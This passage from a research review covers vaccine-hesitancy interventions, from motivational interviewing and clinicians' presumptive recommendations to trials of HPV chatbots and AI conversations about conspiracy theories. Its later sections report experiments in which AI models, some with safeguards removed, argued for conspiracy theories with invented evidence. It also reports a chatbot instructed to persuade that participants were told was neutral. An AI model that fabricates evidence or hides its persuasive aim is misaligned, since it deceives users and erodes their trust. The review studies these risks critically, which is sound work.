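A French trial of 733 mothers compared motivational interviews led by midwives with a leaflet. *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews* reports that hesitancy fell 5.8 points more on a 100-point scale immediately after the interview than after the leaflet. Ramalli, Cogordan and colleagues (2026) report in *Sustained impact of motivational interviewing on reducing vaccine hesitancy among postpartum mothers* that the interview's advantage was 10.1 points about seven months later.

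That estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction. Only 407 mothers answered the later questionnaire. Among them, average hesitancy fell from 32.5 to 24.1 after a session and from 29.9 to 25.8 after a leaflet, so the session's advantage was 4.3 points. Ramalli and colleagues reached 10.1 by adjusting for mothers' characteristics and for which mothers dropped out. Their method is recognised, but the adjustment more than doubled the estimate, so the result is only as reliable as the model they used. Some benefit probably lasted. The trial did not measure vaccinations, partly because French law requires most childhood vaccines, which left little room for improvement.

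### Announcing first, then listening

The two approaches are compatible, and professional advice now tends to combine them. NEJM Clinician, a medical summary service, favours a presumptive recommendation followed by respectful engagement. A 2024 report from the American Academy of Pediatrics also includes both, according to *Successful Interventions to Improve Pediatric Vaccine Uptake in Hesitant Cohorts*.

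Support for the combination comes mainly from a trial that Amanda Dempsey and colleagues published in 2018. *The potential population‐based impact of an HPV vaccination intervention in Colorado* gives results from 16 practices, half of which received communication training. In the trained practices, the share of adolescents who started HPV vaccination rose by 9.5 percentage points more than in the other practices, and the share who completed the series rose by 4.4 points more. But the trained practices also received fact sheets, a website for parents, pictures of diseases and a decision aid, so the trial can't show how much the conversations contributed.

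Opel and colleagues then tested the combination on the parents it is mainly meant for, those with negative views of vaccines. Their trial covered 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado and analysed 937 of these parents' infants. Clinicians in half of the clinics learned to announce the vaccines and to switch to motivational interviewing if a parent resisted. The training made no detectable difference to the main outcome, the share of days up to 19 months of age on which a child was behind on vaccines (ratio 1.06, interval 0.69 to 1.63).

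The odds of a child having every vaccine on time were 1.45 times as high with the training, but the confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 3.04. The odds were 2.47 times as high in Washington, where the interval started just above 1, and 0.79 times as high in Colorado. Opel and colleagues added the comparison by state after planning the trial, so the Washington result could easily be due to chance.

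The trial was also much less precise than its size suggests. Families at the same clinic tend to behave alike, so each extra family from that clinic adds less information than a family from a new one. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if clinics don't differ and 1 if everyone at a clinic has the same outcome. The loss of information is roughly

design effect = 1 + (families per clinic − 1) × intraclass correlation

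Opel and colleagues planned for a correlation of 0.02 between families at the same clinic. With 39 families per clinic, the design effect would have been about 1.8, making the 937 families statistically equivalent to about 530 independent ones. The actual correlation was 0.09, which gives a design effect of 4.4 and makes them equivalent to about 210. Opel and colleagues estimate they would have needed 62 clinics.

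So the combination may still help doubtful parents, but nobody has shown that it does for early childhood vaccines. The pandemic also stopped the team from filming enough visits to check whether clinicians used the method. Opel and colleagues suggest that earlier trials succeeded mainly with parents who had no negative views, since those parents were the majority. If so, an announcement helps willing parents who might have delayed the vaccine, but does much less for parents who believe the flu myth.

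### A chatbot trained to interview

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, tested whether software could do motivational interviewing. They recruited 177 adults in Hong Kong who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine or had taken one only because the government, a school or an employer required it. Most had already had three doses. Each week for five weeks, half the participants worked through an online lesson and discussed it with a chatbot called Auricle, while the others received messages with links to government web pages. Both groups took weekly quizzes.

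The main outcome, general vaccine hesitancy, did not differ clearly between the groups at any point. Straight after the programme, though, readiness to have a COVID-19 vaccine averaged 4.5 out of 10 in the chatbot group and 3.1 in the control group. Three months later the gap had halved and was no longer statistically significant, and by six months it was 0.2. The gap in trust in the government's vaccine information also shrank, from 11.5 points out of 100 to 2.4 by three months. The trial did not measure vaccinations.

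Auricle also asked its users each week how ready they felt, and their average answer rose from 6.0 to 7.5 out of 10. On the researchers' questionnaire, the same group averaged only 4.5 at the end. The people still chatting in week five may have been the keener ones, and some may have given the chatbot the answer that seemed to be expected. A developer who judged such a system by its own conversation logs would overestimate how well it worked.

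The result is weak evidence about motivational interviewing itself, because the chatbot group also had better lessons. Auricle followed dialogue paths that programmers had laid out, so it was less flexible than current models such as GPT-4o. In a separate trial, researchers scored GPT-4o's vaccine conversations for motivational interviewing. One Auricle user complained that the conversations were long and repetitive. Another wanted help making appointments rather than more information.

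### Is the announcement fair to parents?

Opel and colleagues knew from the start that their findings conflicted with the ideal of shared decision-making in medicine. *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy* recounts their dispute with Julie Leask and colleagues. Opel's group suggested that clinicians might need to reconsider participatory openings if presumptive ones led more parents to vaccinate. Leask's group replied that the research misrepresented participatory decision-making and so undervalued it. They also warned that presumptive openings could encourage mere "acquiescence" and damage trust, which might eventually reduce vaccination.

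There is a good case for announcing the vaccine. "Your daughter is due for her flu vaccine" is true if the schedule recommends it, and the parent learns what the profession advises and can still say no. A doctor who asks "What do you want to do?" about a vaccine, but not about weighing the baby, implies that the vaccine is more doubtful, so asking isn't neutral either. The child, who can't take part in the decision, also benefits from the vaccine.

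The case against the presumptive opening is that refusing may be harder than it looks. The parent would have to interrupt someone who has more knowledge and status, is short of time, and whose help the family may soon need. Some parents will not ask questions they would have liked to ask. In the recorded visits, parents voiced less resistance after a presumptive opening but also liked the visit less. This could be because some of them were suppressing doubts, or because people simply prefer being asked. A follow-up survey could help to separate the two explanations by asking parents who had agreed whether they felt free to refuse and whether they would make the same choice again.

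Opel's examples of presumptive openings include "Sara is due for 2 shots today" and "Well, we have to do some shots." Only the second suggests that the parent has no choice, which is false where the vaccine is voluntary. A clinician could announce the vaccine, give the reason in a sentence and ask whether the parent has any questions before anyone prepares a syringe. This would keep the recommendation clear and make it easier for parents to object, though it might also lose some of the extra vaccinations, namely those of parents who would otherwise have had doubts and not voiced them.

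Motivational interviewing does better in this respect. In the French trial, 96% of mothers said the session had respected their views. But Miller and Rollnick themselves called the method "directive", and the counsellor listens for reasons to change and dwells on them. The nurse in the example chose to pick up on the missed week of school rather than the cousin's illness. This seems fair as long as the parent knows that the nurse recommends the vaccine and gets honest answers about its drawbacks, but it would be harder to defend if the counsellor posed as a neutral listener.

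### What carries over to an assistant

When a clinician announces a vaccine, the child gets it unless the parent objects. An assistant's announcement doesn't create the same default, because the child stays unvaccinated if the parent says nothing. An assistant can still tell the parent that US paediatricians recommend the flu vaccine for all children from six months, but it usually can't see the child's records, so it shouldn't state as a fact that the child is due. An assistant that can book appointments could recreate the default by booking one unless the parent objects, but it should ask first, because the parent came with a question and hasn't agreed to anything.

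The doctor's authority doesn't carry over to an assistant either, and even a familiar doctor may have less influence outside the consulting room. CIDRAP's *Doctor video, infographic urging flu vaccination works to increase uptake in kids* describes a trial of 22,233 patients at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which some received a video message from their physician or an infographic with the physician's photo. Neither raised flu vaccination overall, although both raised it among children. An assistant has no licence and no history with the family, so it has less reason to expect deference and should not seek it by sounding like the family's doctor.

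An assistant can use parts of motivational interviewing. Asking what the parent has heard is useful, because the remark about flu could reflect a myth, a sore arm or a clinic's opening hours. But a parent who asks whether the vaccine causes flu has already given permission to be told. The assistant can answer first and then ask one question, such as whether something happened that made them wonder. Replying with three questions about their feelings would withhold a simple answer. Reflecting a parent's words back also needs care, because "So the vaccine made your cousin ill" may read as agreement on a screen.

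The short, specific reply that Shah and colleagues tested transfers best to an assistant. In it, the doctor acknowledged the parents' concern and explained the facts. This approach needs no appointment, and it worked on video with a doctor the parents had never met, though the effect was small and the experiment measured only intention. In the same experiment, firmer urging made the doctor sound more insistent without clearly changing what parents planned to do. An assistant that has answered the question and said what doctors recommend therefore has little reason to keep pressing.

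## Three trials of chatbots for parents deciding on the HPV vaccine

Three randomised trials on the HPV vaccine have tested chatbots that, unlike the scripted one in Hong Kong, compose their own replies. In China, parents who had access to a chatbot for two weeks were almost four times as likely as a control group to book or obtain the vaccine for their daughters. In the other two trials, a short persuasive chat raised people's intention to vaccinate their children by about as much as a government web page or brochure did.

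Much of this difference probably comes from which parents the researchers recruited and what they gave the control group. All three teams used OpenAI models released in 2023 or 2024. Newer models may be more persuasive, so the comparison with leaflets could change.

### Two weeks of access through Chinese schools

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, worked with ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui province in the first half of 2024. Parents there had to pay for the vaccine, about $48 a dose for a Chinese-made version. Many preferred an imported one that covers more types of the virus, but it cost about $183 a dose and usually meant waiting six months or more.

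The team randomised 180 school classes, so either all the participating parents in a class had the chatbot or none did. The chatbot combined GPT-4 with a database of material from Chinese health authorities. Before each answer, the software looked up relevant passages and gave them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The database covered safety, effectiveness, common rumours, prices and where to book. Parents could talk to an "expert" persona, which gave detailed answers with references, or a "nurse" persona, which was warmer. Coordinators sent parents the link every four days as a reminder. Parents in the control group received only the usual local promotion of the vaccine, and could use the chatbot after the trial.

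| After two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Booked or vaccinated | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Of these, booked only | 75 | 24 |
| Of these, vaccinated | 17 | 1 |
| Said they had consulted a health professional | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate, before and after | 74.3%, then 70.9% | 72.1%, then 68.1% |
| High confidence in the vaccine, before and after | 61.4%, then 66.5% | 57.8%, then 60.3% |
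| Knowledge score out of 10, before and after | 6.3, then 7.1 | 6.1, then 6.2 |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Hou and colleagues estimate that parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to book or vaccinate (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 5.97). In absolute terms, that is about one extra booking or vaccination for every 19 parents. Most of these were bookings, which parents reported themselves. The researchers could check only completed vaccinations against official records, and the gain in those was about one for every 80 parents. Because the price was high and the wait was long, some bookings may not have led to vaccination. Two weeks is also too short to distinguish parents who would never have booked without the chatbot from those who would have booked in the summer anyway.

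Missing data are a smaller problem. Hou and colleagues randomised 3,304 parents but had no usable second survey from 633 of them, about 19% of each group. If none of the missing parents had booked or vaccinated, the shares would be 5.7% in the chatbot group and 1.5% in the control group. Even then, more than a fifth of the missing control parents would have had to book or vaccinate for the two groups to be equal.

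### More bookings without more willingness

Willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and changes in willingness and confidence did not differ significantly between them. That seems odd given the fourfold rise in bookings, especially since Hou and colleagues counted every parent who had booked as "strongly willing". About 73% of parents were willing at the start, and because the researchers had excluded those who had already booked or vaccinated, many parents were willing but had not yet acted. A chatbot that told them what the vaccine cost and where to get it could prompt some of them to book without changing anyone's attitude.

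The chatbot corrected some misbeliefs. Four of the ten questions on the knowledge test required parents to recognise rumours. The average score on these four rose from 2.5 to 2.7 in the chatbot group and stayed at about 2.4 in the control group. The adjusted difference is roughly *d* = 0.2, about half the average effect of corrections of science misinformation. Of the 1,051 parents who had a recorded conversation, 89% asked about safety or side effects.

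The rise in consultations could be the most useful result, because a doctor or nurse can check a child's records and is accountable for the advice. But parents reported these consultations themselves, in a survey after two weeks of access to a chatbot that called itself an expert and a nurse, so some may have counted their chats with it as consultations. Hou and colleagues say so few consultations led to a booking because the vaccine was expensive and in short supply.

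It is also unclear how much the conversations contributed. Of the 1,051 parents with a recorded conversation, 69 (6.6%) booked or vaccinated. Of the 243 parents in the chatbot group with no recorded conversation, 23 (9.5%) did. This difference could easily be chance, but if the conversations were the main reason parents acted, the rate should have been much lower among parents with no recorded conversation. Some of the 243 probably did use the chatbot, either under details that the researchers could not match or through a spouse. Others may just have responded to the regular reminders, which Hou and colleagues acknowledge may have increased interest in the vaccine on their own.

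The researchers also conclude that the nurse persona worked better than the expert, and credit its simpler, more conversational language. Among parents who used the nurse at least once, 9.6% booked an appointment or had their child vaccinated, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert. But parents chose the persona themselves, and the nurse group includes everyone who tried both. Parents who tried both were probably more interested already. Parents who used the chatbot more than twice also booked more often, but a parent who is about to book has a good reason to come back and check the price. The number of questions a parent asked made no clear difference.

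### Against government web pages

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of chatbots in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, the published version of the trial mentioned earlier for its results on written material. They randomised 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose child was eligible for the HPV vaccine and had not, or might not have, received it. ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) gives further details. At the start, parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at only 27 out of 100 on average.

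One group received no message. Another read a text of 589 to 680 words from their own country's health agency, and the text stayed on the screen for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers had instructed the model to encourage vaccination and told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. For one group GPT-4o wrote in its default style, and for the other it used a more conversational tone and kept each message to three sentences.

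| Effect on intention compared with no message (*d*) | Straight after | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government material | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Default chatbot | 0.48 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Conversational chatbot | 0.33 | 0.11 | No clear effect |

Immediately afterwards, the default chatbot and the government material scored almost the same, and the conversational chatbot scored 5 points lower than the government material on the 100-point scale. The gain from reading the government material was 13.5 points at first and 5.9 points after 45 days. Its *d* fell by a larger proportion, from 0.53 to 0.17, because the researchers divided by a larger standard deviation at the later survey.

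None of the interventions increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated, and none clearly increased clicks on a link for scheduling a vaccination. Fewer parents finished the first session in the chatbot groups than in the others. If the parents who left were those who disliked the chatbot's arguments, the results from the remaining parents would make the chatbots look more effective than they were.

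After 45 days, only the written material still had a statistically significant effect. But one effect can be significant and another not, even when the difference between them could be due to chance. The evidence that the effect of reading lasts longer than that of chatting is therefore weaker than the evidence that chatting initially worked no better than reading.

The tie is less surprising given how little the parents typed. According to ReachMD, they wrote an average of 63 words, while the default chatbot wrote 821 and the conversational one 373. Parents with the default chatbot were mostly reading, and they received more text than those who read the web page. Both groups got a few hundred words in favour of the vaccine in a few minutes.

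### Against a brochure, with more people

Xu and colleagues, in *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, ran a larger trial in October 2025 with 7,368 Americans who either had unvaccinated eligible children or had no children yet. All had rated their likelihood of vaccinating a child against HPV below 75 out of 100. Some had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them. Others read a CDC brochure, and a control group chatted with the model about an unrelated topic. An unrelated chat is a better control than no contact because it separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of using a chatbot.

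Compared with the control group, the persuasive chat raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The chat's lead of about two points was not statistically significant. Rough 95% confidence intervals for that lead, calculated from the published figures, are −1.3 to 4.7 points for sons and −0.6 to 5.0 for daughters, so the chat might be slightly worse than the brochure or up to about five points better. This fits well with the result from Sehgal and colleagues, although many of these participants were answering about hypothetical children.

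More people dropped out after being assigned the chat (12%) or the brochure (14%) than the unrelated chat used as a control (5%), which makes comparisons with the control group a little less reliable. The results still held when Xu and colleagues assumed that people who dropped out had not changed their minds. The comparison between chat and brochure is more reliable because their dropout rates were similar.

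Xu and colleagues found that the chat was more likely than the brochure to produce very large gains, such as more than 30 points, an advantage that averages may hide. Perhaps some people have one particular question that the brochure does not answer, and change their minds once they get an answer. However, the team looked for large gains only after seeing the data, so another trial would need to confirm the pattern.

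To check accuracy, Xu and colleagues had a separate AI model with web search examine all 15,559 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in the trial. It judged 0.4% of them, or about 60, medically inaccurate. That rate is low, but a parent's chance of receiving an error grows with the number of claims. If each parent received ten claims, and each claim had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrong, about 4% of parents would receive at least one inaccurate claim. By contrast, a health agency can have experts check every line of a brochure before anyone reads it, and can correct a mistake for everyone at once.

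### Does the style of the conversation matter?

In an early analysis of 449 chats, Sehgal's team looked for features of the conversations that went with higher intentions to vaccinate. They had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rate how much each chat used each of 23 persuasive strategies, such as telling personal stories or addressing safety. They then compared these ratings with parents' intentions after the chat, adjusting for their intentions beforehand.

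Parents' intentions to vaccinate were higher after chats that focused more on herd immunity (the protection of others when enough people are vaccinated) and less on safety. They were also higher after chats that focused more on trusted experts and further resources and less on evidence. The team separately rated the use of motivational interviewing techniques. Affirming the parent and sharing knowledge were both associated with higher intentions, but open questions and reflective listening were not.

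The analysis doesn't show that an assistant should say less about safety and evidence, because a parent's attitude can shape the conversation, as may have happened in the recorded clinic visits. Suppose two parents both rate their likelihood of vaccinating at 30. One is afraid that the vaccine causes infertility and keeps asking about it, so the chatbot spends the conversation on safety studies. The other has never thought about the vaccine and soon says it sounds sensible, so the chatbot praises the decision and suggests calling the paediatrician. The second parent will probably end up more willing, and the analysis will link safety evidence to low intentions and affirmation to high ones. Adjusting for the first rating can't correct for the difference in attitude, because both parents gave the same rating.

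The results also changed with the statistical method, and a second technique linked offering resources to lower intentions to vaccinate instead of higher ones. In that analysis, empathy had the strongest negative link to intentions, probably because the chatbot expressed more of it to parents who were upset or resistant, not because it put them off. The team also had not systematically checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings. Researchers would have to assign strategies at random to find out which ones work.

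Sehgal and colleagues compared a short conversational style with the chatbot's default style. The conversational style seemed slightly less effective at first, but the confidence intervals overlap considerably (0.17 to 0.49, against 0.30 to 0.65 for the default). After 15 days, only the conversational style still had an effect, and it was small. The conversational chatbot gave parents less than half as much text, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a friendlier tone from that of a shorter explanation.

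This is weak support for the popular idea that a vaccine chatbot should sound more like a friend. Researchers at the University of Maryland are nevertheless developing a chatbot that adapts to parents' concerns and communication styles, according to the university's *UMD researchers will use AI to help boost HPV vaccine confidence*. A good test of that system would give another group of parents the same facts in a fixed style. Until someone runs that test, an assistant can reasonably choose a length that suits the question, as long as it doesn't leave out an important fact to be brief.

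### Why the Chinese result looks so much better

| | Hou and colleagues | Sehgal and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting attitude | 73% willing | Average likelihood of 27 out of 100 | Likelihood below 75 out of 100 |
| Comparison | Usual care | No message, or government material | Unrelated chat, or CDC brochure |
| Contact with the chatbot | Two weeks' access with reminders | One chat of at least three minutes | One short chat |
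| Main outcome | Booking or vaccination | Intention | Intention |
| Chatbot against the weaker control | 7.1% against 1.8% | *d* = 0.48 or 0.33 | 8 to 10 points higher |
| Chatbot against written material | Not tested | No better | No clear difference |

The trials' different control groups explain part of the contrast in their results. "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test," said Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the Sehgal trial's senior author, in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026). Hou and colleagues cannot show whether a leaflet with the same facts, prices and clinic addresses, sent every four days, would have produced as many bookings. If Sehgal and colleagues had compared their chatbot only with no message, they too could have reported a clear success, at least on intentions.

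But their comparison may be too kind to written material. Participants had to keep the government page on screen for three minutes, and few parents at home would do that. Sehgal himself concedes in the same article that parents might not choose to, and that chatbots are more interactive. What a health service gains by offering something depends on how many people use it:

effect of offering = share of parents who use it × average effect on those who do

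Suppose a chatbot and a web page each raise intention to vaccinate by 12 points among parents who use them. If 80% of parents open the chatbot and 40% read the page, offering the chatbot raises average intention by 9.6 points and offering the page raises it by 4.8. These percentages are hypothetical, though Hou and colleagues confirmed that 81% of the parents they offered a chatbot opened it, with reminders. A trial could settle which offer leads to more vaccinations by sending some parents a link to a chatbot and others a link to a good web page, then counting vaccinations in both groups, including parents who never clicked.

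Time spent chatting probably explains less than the two-week period suggests. Parents in the Hou trial typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the minimum chat in the Sehgal trial. But they could also come back, and they received several reminders. If the longer period mattered, it was probably because the reminders kept the vaccine in parents' minds.

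The trials recruited very different parents. Most of those in China wanted the vaccine, and fewer than 5% of Chinese girls aged 9 to 14 had received it, so a typical parent in the trial was willing but had not acted. In Britain, where the health service offers the vaccine free at school, parents of unvaccinated teenagers have often refused or missed an offer. Sehgal and colleagues recruited such parents in all three countries, and their low average rating suggests that many had real objections. Telling a parent with objections where to book doesn't help much. Some parents in China may have lacked only practical information, though a chatbot could not reduce the price or the wait.

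Those conditions are already changing. In September 2025, China announced that it would include the HPV vaccine in its national immunisation programme, according to *Effectiveness of information interventions in reducing HPV vaccine hesitancy*, a 2026 survey experiment in the country. Hou and colleagues warn that their result may not apply where the vaccine is publicly funded and routinely given in schools. Once the vaccine is free, a larger share of the parents who have not vaccinated their children will be doubtful about it, so a chatbot that mainly helps willing parents could be less useful.

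The trials' vaccination results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in vaccinations, but they had only about 320 parents per group. If 5% of each group had vaccinated their child within 45 days, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.4 percentage points, even if every parent had answered the last survey. The trial in China found a gain of 1.2 points in completed vaccinations, and the Sehgal trial could have missed a gain that small.

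Penn Engineering reports that the Sehgal team now hopes to test chatbots that also schedule appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians. This seems sensible, since large reviews have found that practical help raises vaccine uptake much more than information does. But unless the control group gets the same help without the chatbot, reminders alone might explain a success, as they might in the Chinese trial.

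### What people knew about the chatbot's aim

None of the three teams tested whether telling people the chatbot's purpose would change its effect. In China, parents signed a consent form that explained the purpose of the study, and the chatbot reached them through a school-based project with local health agencies, so most probably expected it to favour the vaccine. Hou and colleagues do not report whether they told parents that it was meant to increase vaccination as well as answer questions. Leesa Lin, one of the trial's lead researchers, told DW that parents generally found the chatbot trustworthy, particularly when credible health institutions introduced it. A familiar institution can help parents judge a source, but it can also lead them to examine the answers less carefully.

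The parents in the Sehgal trial knew less about the chatbot's purpose. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to persuade them very effectively. On the screen before the chat, parents read that its purpose was to see how people and AI discuss complicated topics, and that AI is neutral and non-judgmental. Researchers often keep the aim of an experiment vague so that participants don't just give the answer they think is wanted. But a system instructed to persuade is not neutral, and a parent who believed it was had less reason to wonder what the chatbot was leaving out.

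Participants in the trial by Xu and colleagues could inevitably see whether they had been given a chat or a brochure. They would not know from the format alone that the model had been told to change their minds, though most people would probably work that out after a few messages in favour of the vaccine.

The written materials did not have this problem, because anyone who opens a CDC page about the benefits of a vaccine can see who wrote it and what they recommend. In the Sehgal trial, these materials raised parents' intentions to vaccinate at least as much as a chatbot that parents had been told was neutral. The researchers did not vary openness separately from format, so disclosure could still make a chatbot less persuasive. But the result gives developers little reason to hide a chatbot's purpose to get a larger effect. A trial could test disclosure directly by telling half of the parents,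 before the first message, that the chatbot recommends the vaccine and will try to explain why.

The girls in the Chinese trial were mostly aged 12 to 15, and vaccination there requires their agreement as well as a parent's consent. Hou and colleagues did not communicate with the girls directly, and they list this as a limitation that may have affected the girls' autonomy. An assistant talking to a teenager's parent could suggest that parent and child look at the information together.

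## AI conversations that argue for and against conspiracy theories

In the HPV trials, a short chat with an AI model raised intentions to vaccinate about as much as a leaflet did. AI conversations have worked better against conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had considered nearly impossible to correct. But when researchers later told similar models to argue for conspiracy theories, the conversations increased belief about as much as the earlier ones had reduced it. Few of these conversations were about vaccines, but they are relevant to any health assistant because they show that changing a user's mind is poor evidence that the model told the truth.

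### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The analysis excluded anyone who rated it below 50. The model then received the person's reasons and rating, and an instruction to persuade them "very effectively" to drop the theory. It responded to the person's specific evidence in a three-round conversation that lasted about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. Everyone then rated their sentence again.

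In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale. In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic fell by a similar amount. When the team recontacted participants from the first experiment after ten days and after two months, their belief had not changed significantly since the conversation, whereas the effects of most corrections fade much faster.

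The effect sizes, *d* = 1.15 and 0.79, are two to three times the 0.39 that Chan and Albarracín estimated for corrections of science misinformation. Part of the gap arises because *d* divides the change in scores by their spread. Only believers took part, so the spread of their starting scores was small, about 15 points. With the 25-point spread used in the earlier flu example, the same falls would give *d* = 0.67 and 0.49.

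These figures also come from a paper under correction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published in *Science* in 2026, Phelan explains that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted a corrected dataset in September 2026, covering 2,044 believers with complete ratings, and still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The main finding looks safe. Brendan Nyhan, who ran the early backfire studies, told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments.

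### Which part of the conversation did the work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time, in an experiment with 1,290 conspiracy believers, to find out why the conversations worked.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
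| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version did clearly worse than the original. In that version, the model still said the theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoning together, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them matters most. The experiment also had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was as large as six or seven points.

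The vaccine trials left open whether a chatbot loses its effect if it admits its purpose. In the fifth row, admitting it reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, with a 95% credible interval from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. Openness may therefore weaken the effect, but most of it probably remains.

Warmth seemed to matter little, because the models told to inform or to be brief dropped much of the rapport-building and changed minds just as well. In another experiment with 903 people and a newer model, GPT-5.2, a single message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect (58% to 101%).

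### When few facts are known

A method that depends on evidence should work less well when there is hardly any, as in the first days after a shocking event or an unexplained death following a vaccination. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Within eleven days of each event, they randomly assigned people who suspected a conspiracy to discuss it with a model that argued against it, read a list of the known facts, or chat about something unrelated.

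In both experiments, the debunking conversation lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat (*d* = 0.38 and 0.37) and by about 6 points more than the list. Unlike the brochures in the vaccine trials, the list contained facts but no argument for a conclusion, which may be why the conversation worked better.

Because almost nothing was known about Trump's attacker, the model used less evidence than in conversations about older conspiracy theories and spent more time pointing out what nobody knew yet, asking questions and recommending credible sources. People became less sure that there had been a plot, but their trust in the official explanation did not detectably rise, which seems right given that there was hardly an official explanation to trust. An assistant asked about a new vaccine scare could likewise try to make people less sure of the rumour without leaving them falsely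 confident that investigators have ruled it out.

The conversations had mixed effects on beliefs about later events. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on his property. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that only a select few would ever know the truth about this incident. But the conversation about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church that took place a few weeks later.

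### The same method in reverse

All of these models argued for the conclusion the evidence supported. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans to see what happens when a model argues for the conspiracy theory instead. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100 took part. Starting with undecided people made the comparison fair, because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways. Each participant then talked with a model that was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

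The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third also used the standard version but required it to make only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models from four companies, with their normal safeguards. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued.

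| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

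The fourth company's model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. The other models were about as good at spreading a false belief as at correcting one. The safeguards on standard GPT-4o made almost no difference, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant's confidence that the government sprays "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

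Making more false claims did not clearly make the models more persuasive. Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but persuaded people less. This is only weak evidence because the models differ in many other ways, but a larger study of political persuasion found similar evidence.

Arguing against a conspiracy theory also had some advantages over arguing for it in the experiments. With the first model, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The scale may explain part of this difference. People started at 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

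Correction also reversed the harm. After the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a second model refuted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. The participant who had become 99% sure of chemtrails ended at 10%. But this correction came within minutes, from a model that had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions. A parent misled by a chatbot at home would probably get no such correction. The researchers took their last measurement immediately afterwards, so we can't tell from these experiments how long the false belief or the correction would last.

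In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. AI conversations that argued against a theory cut the proportion of participants who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while conversations that argued for it raised that proportion by 9 points at most. People seem more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe. This is good for public debate, but a health agency watching social media could miss much of the damage, because a parent can decide against a vaccine without posting about it.

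### What a changed mind and a satisfied user leave out

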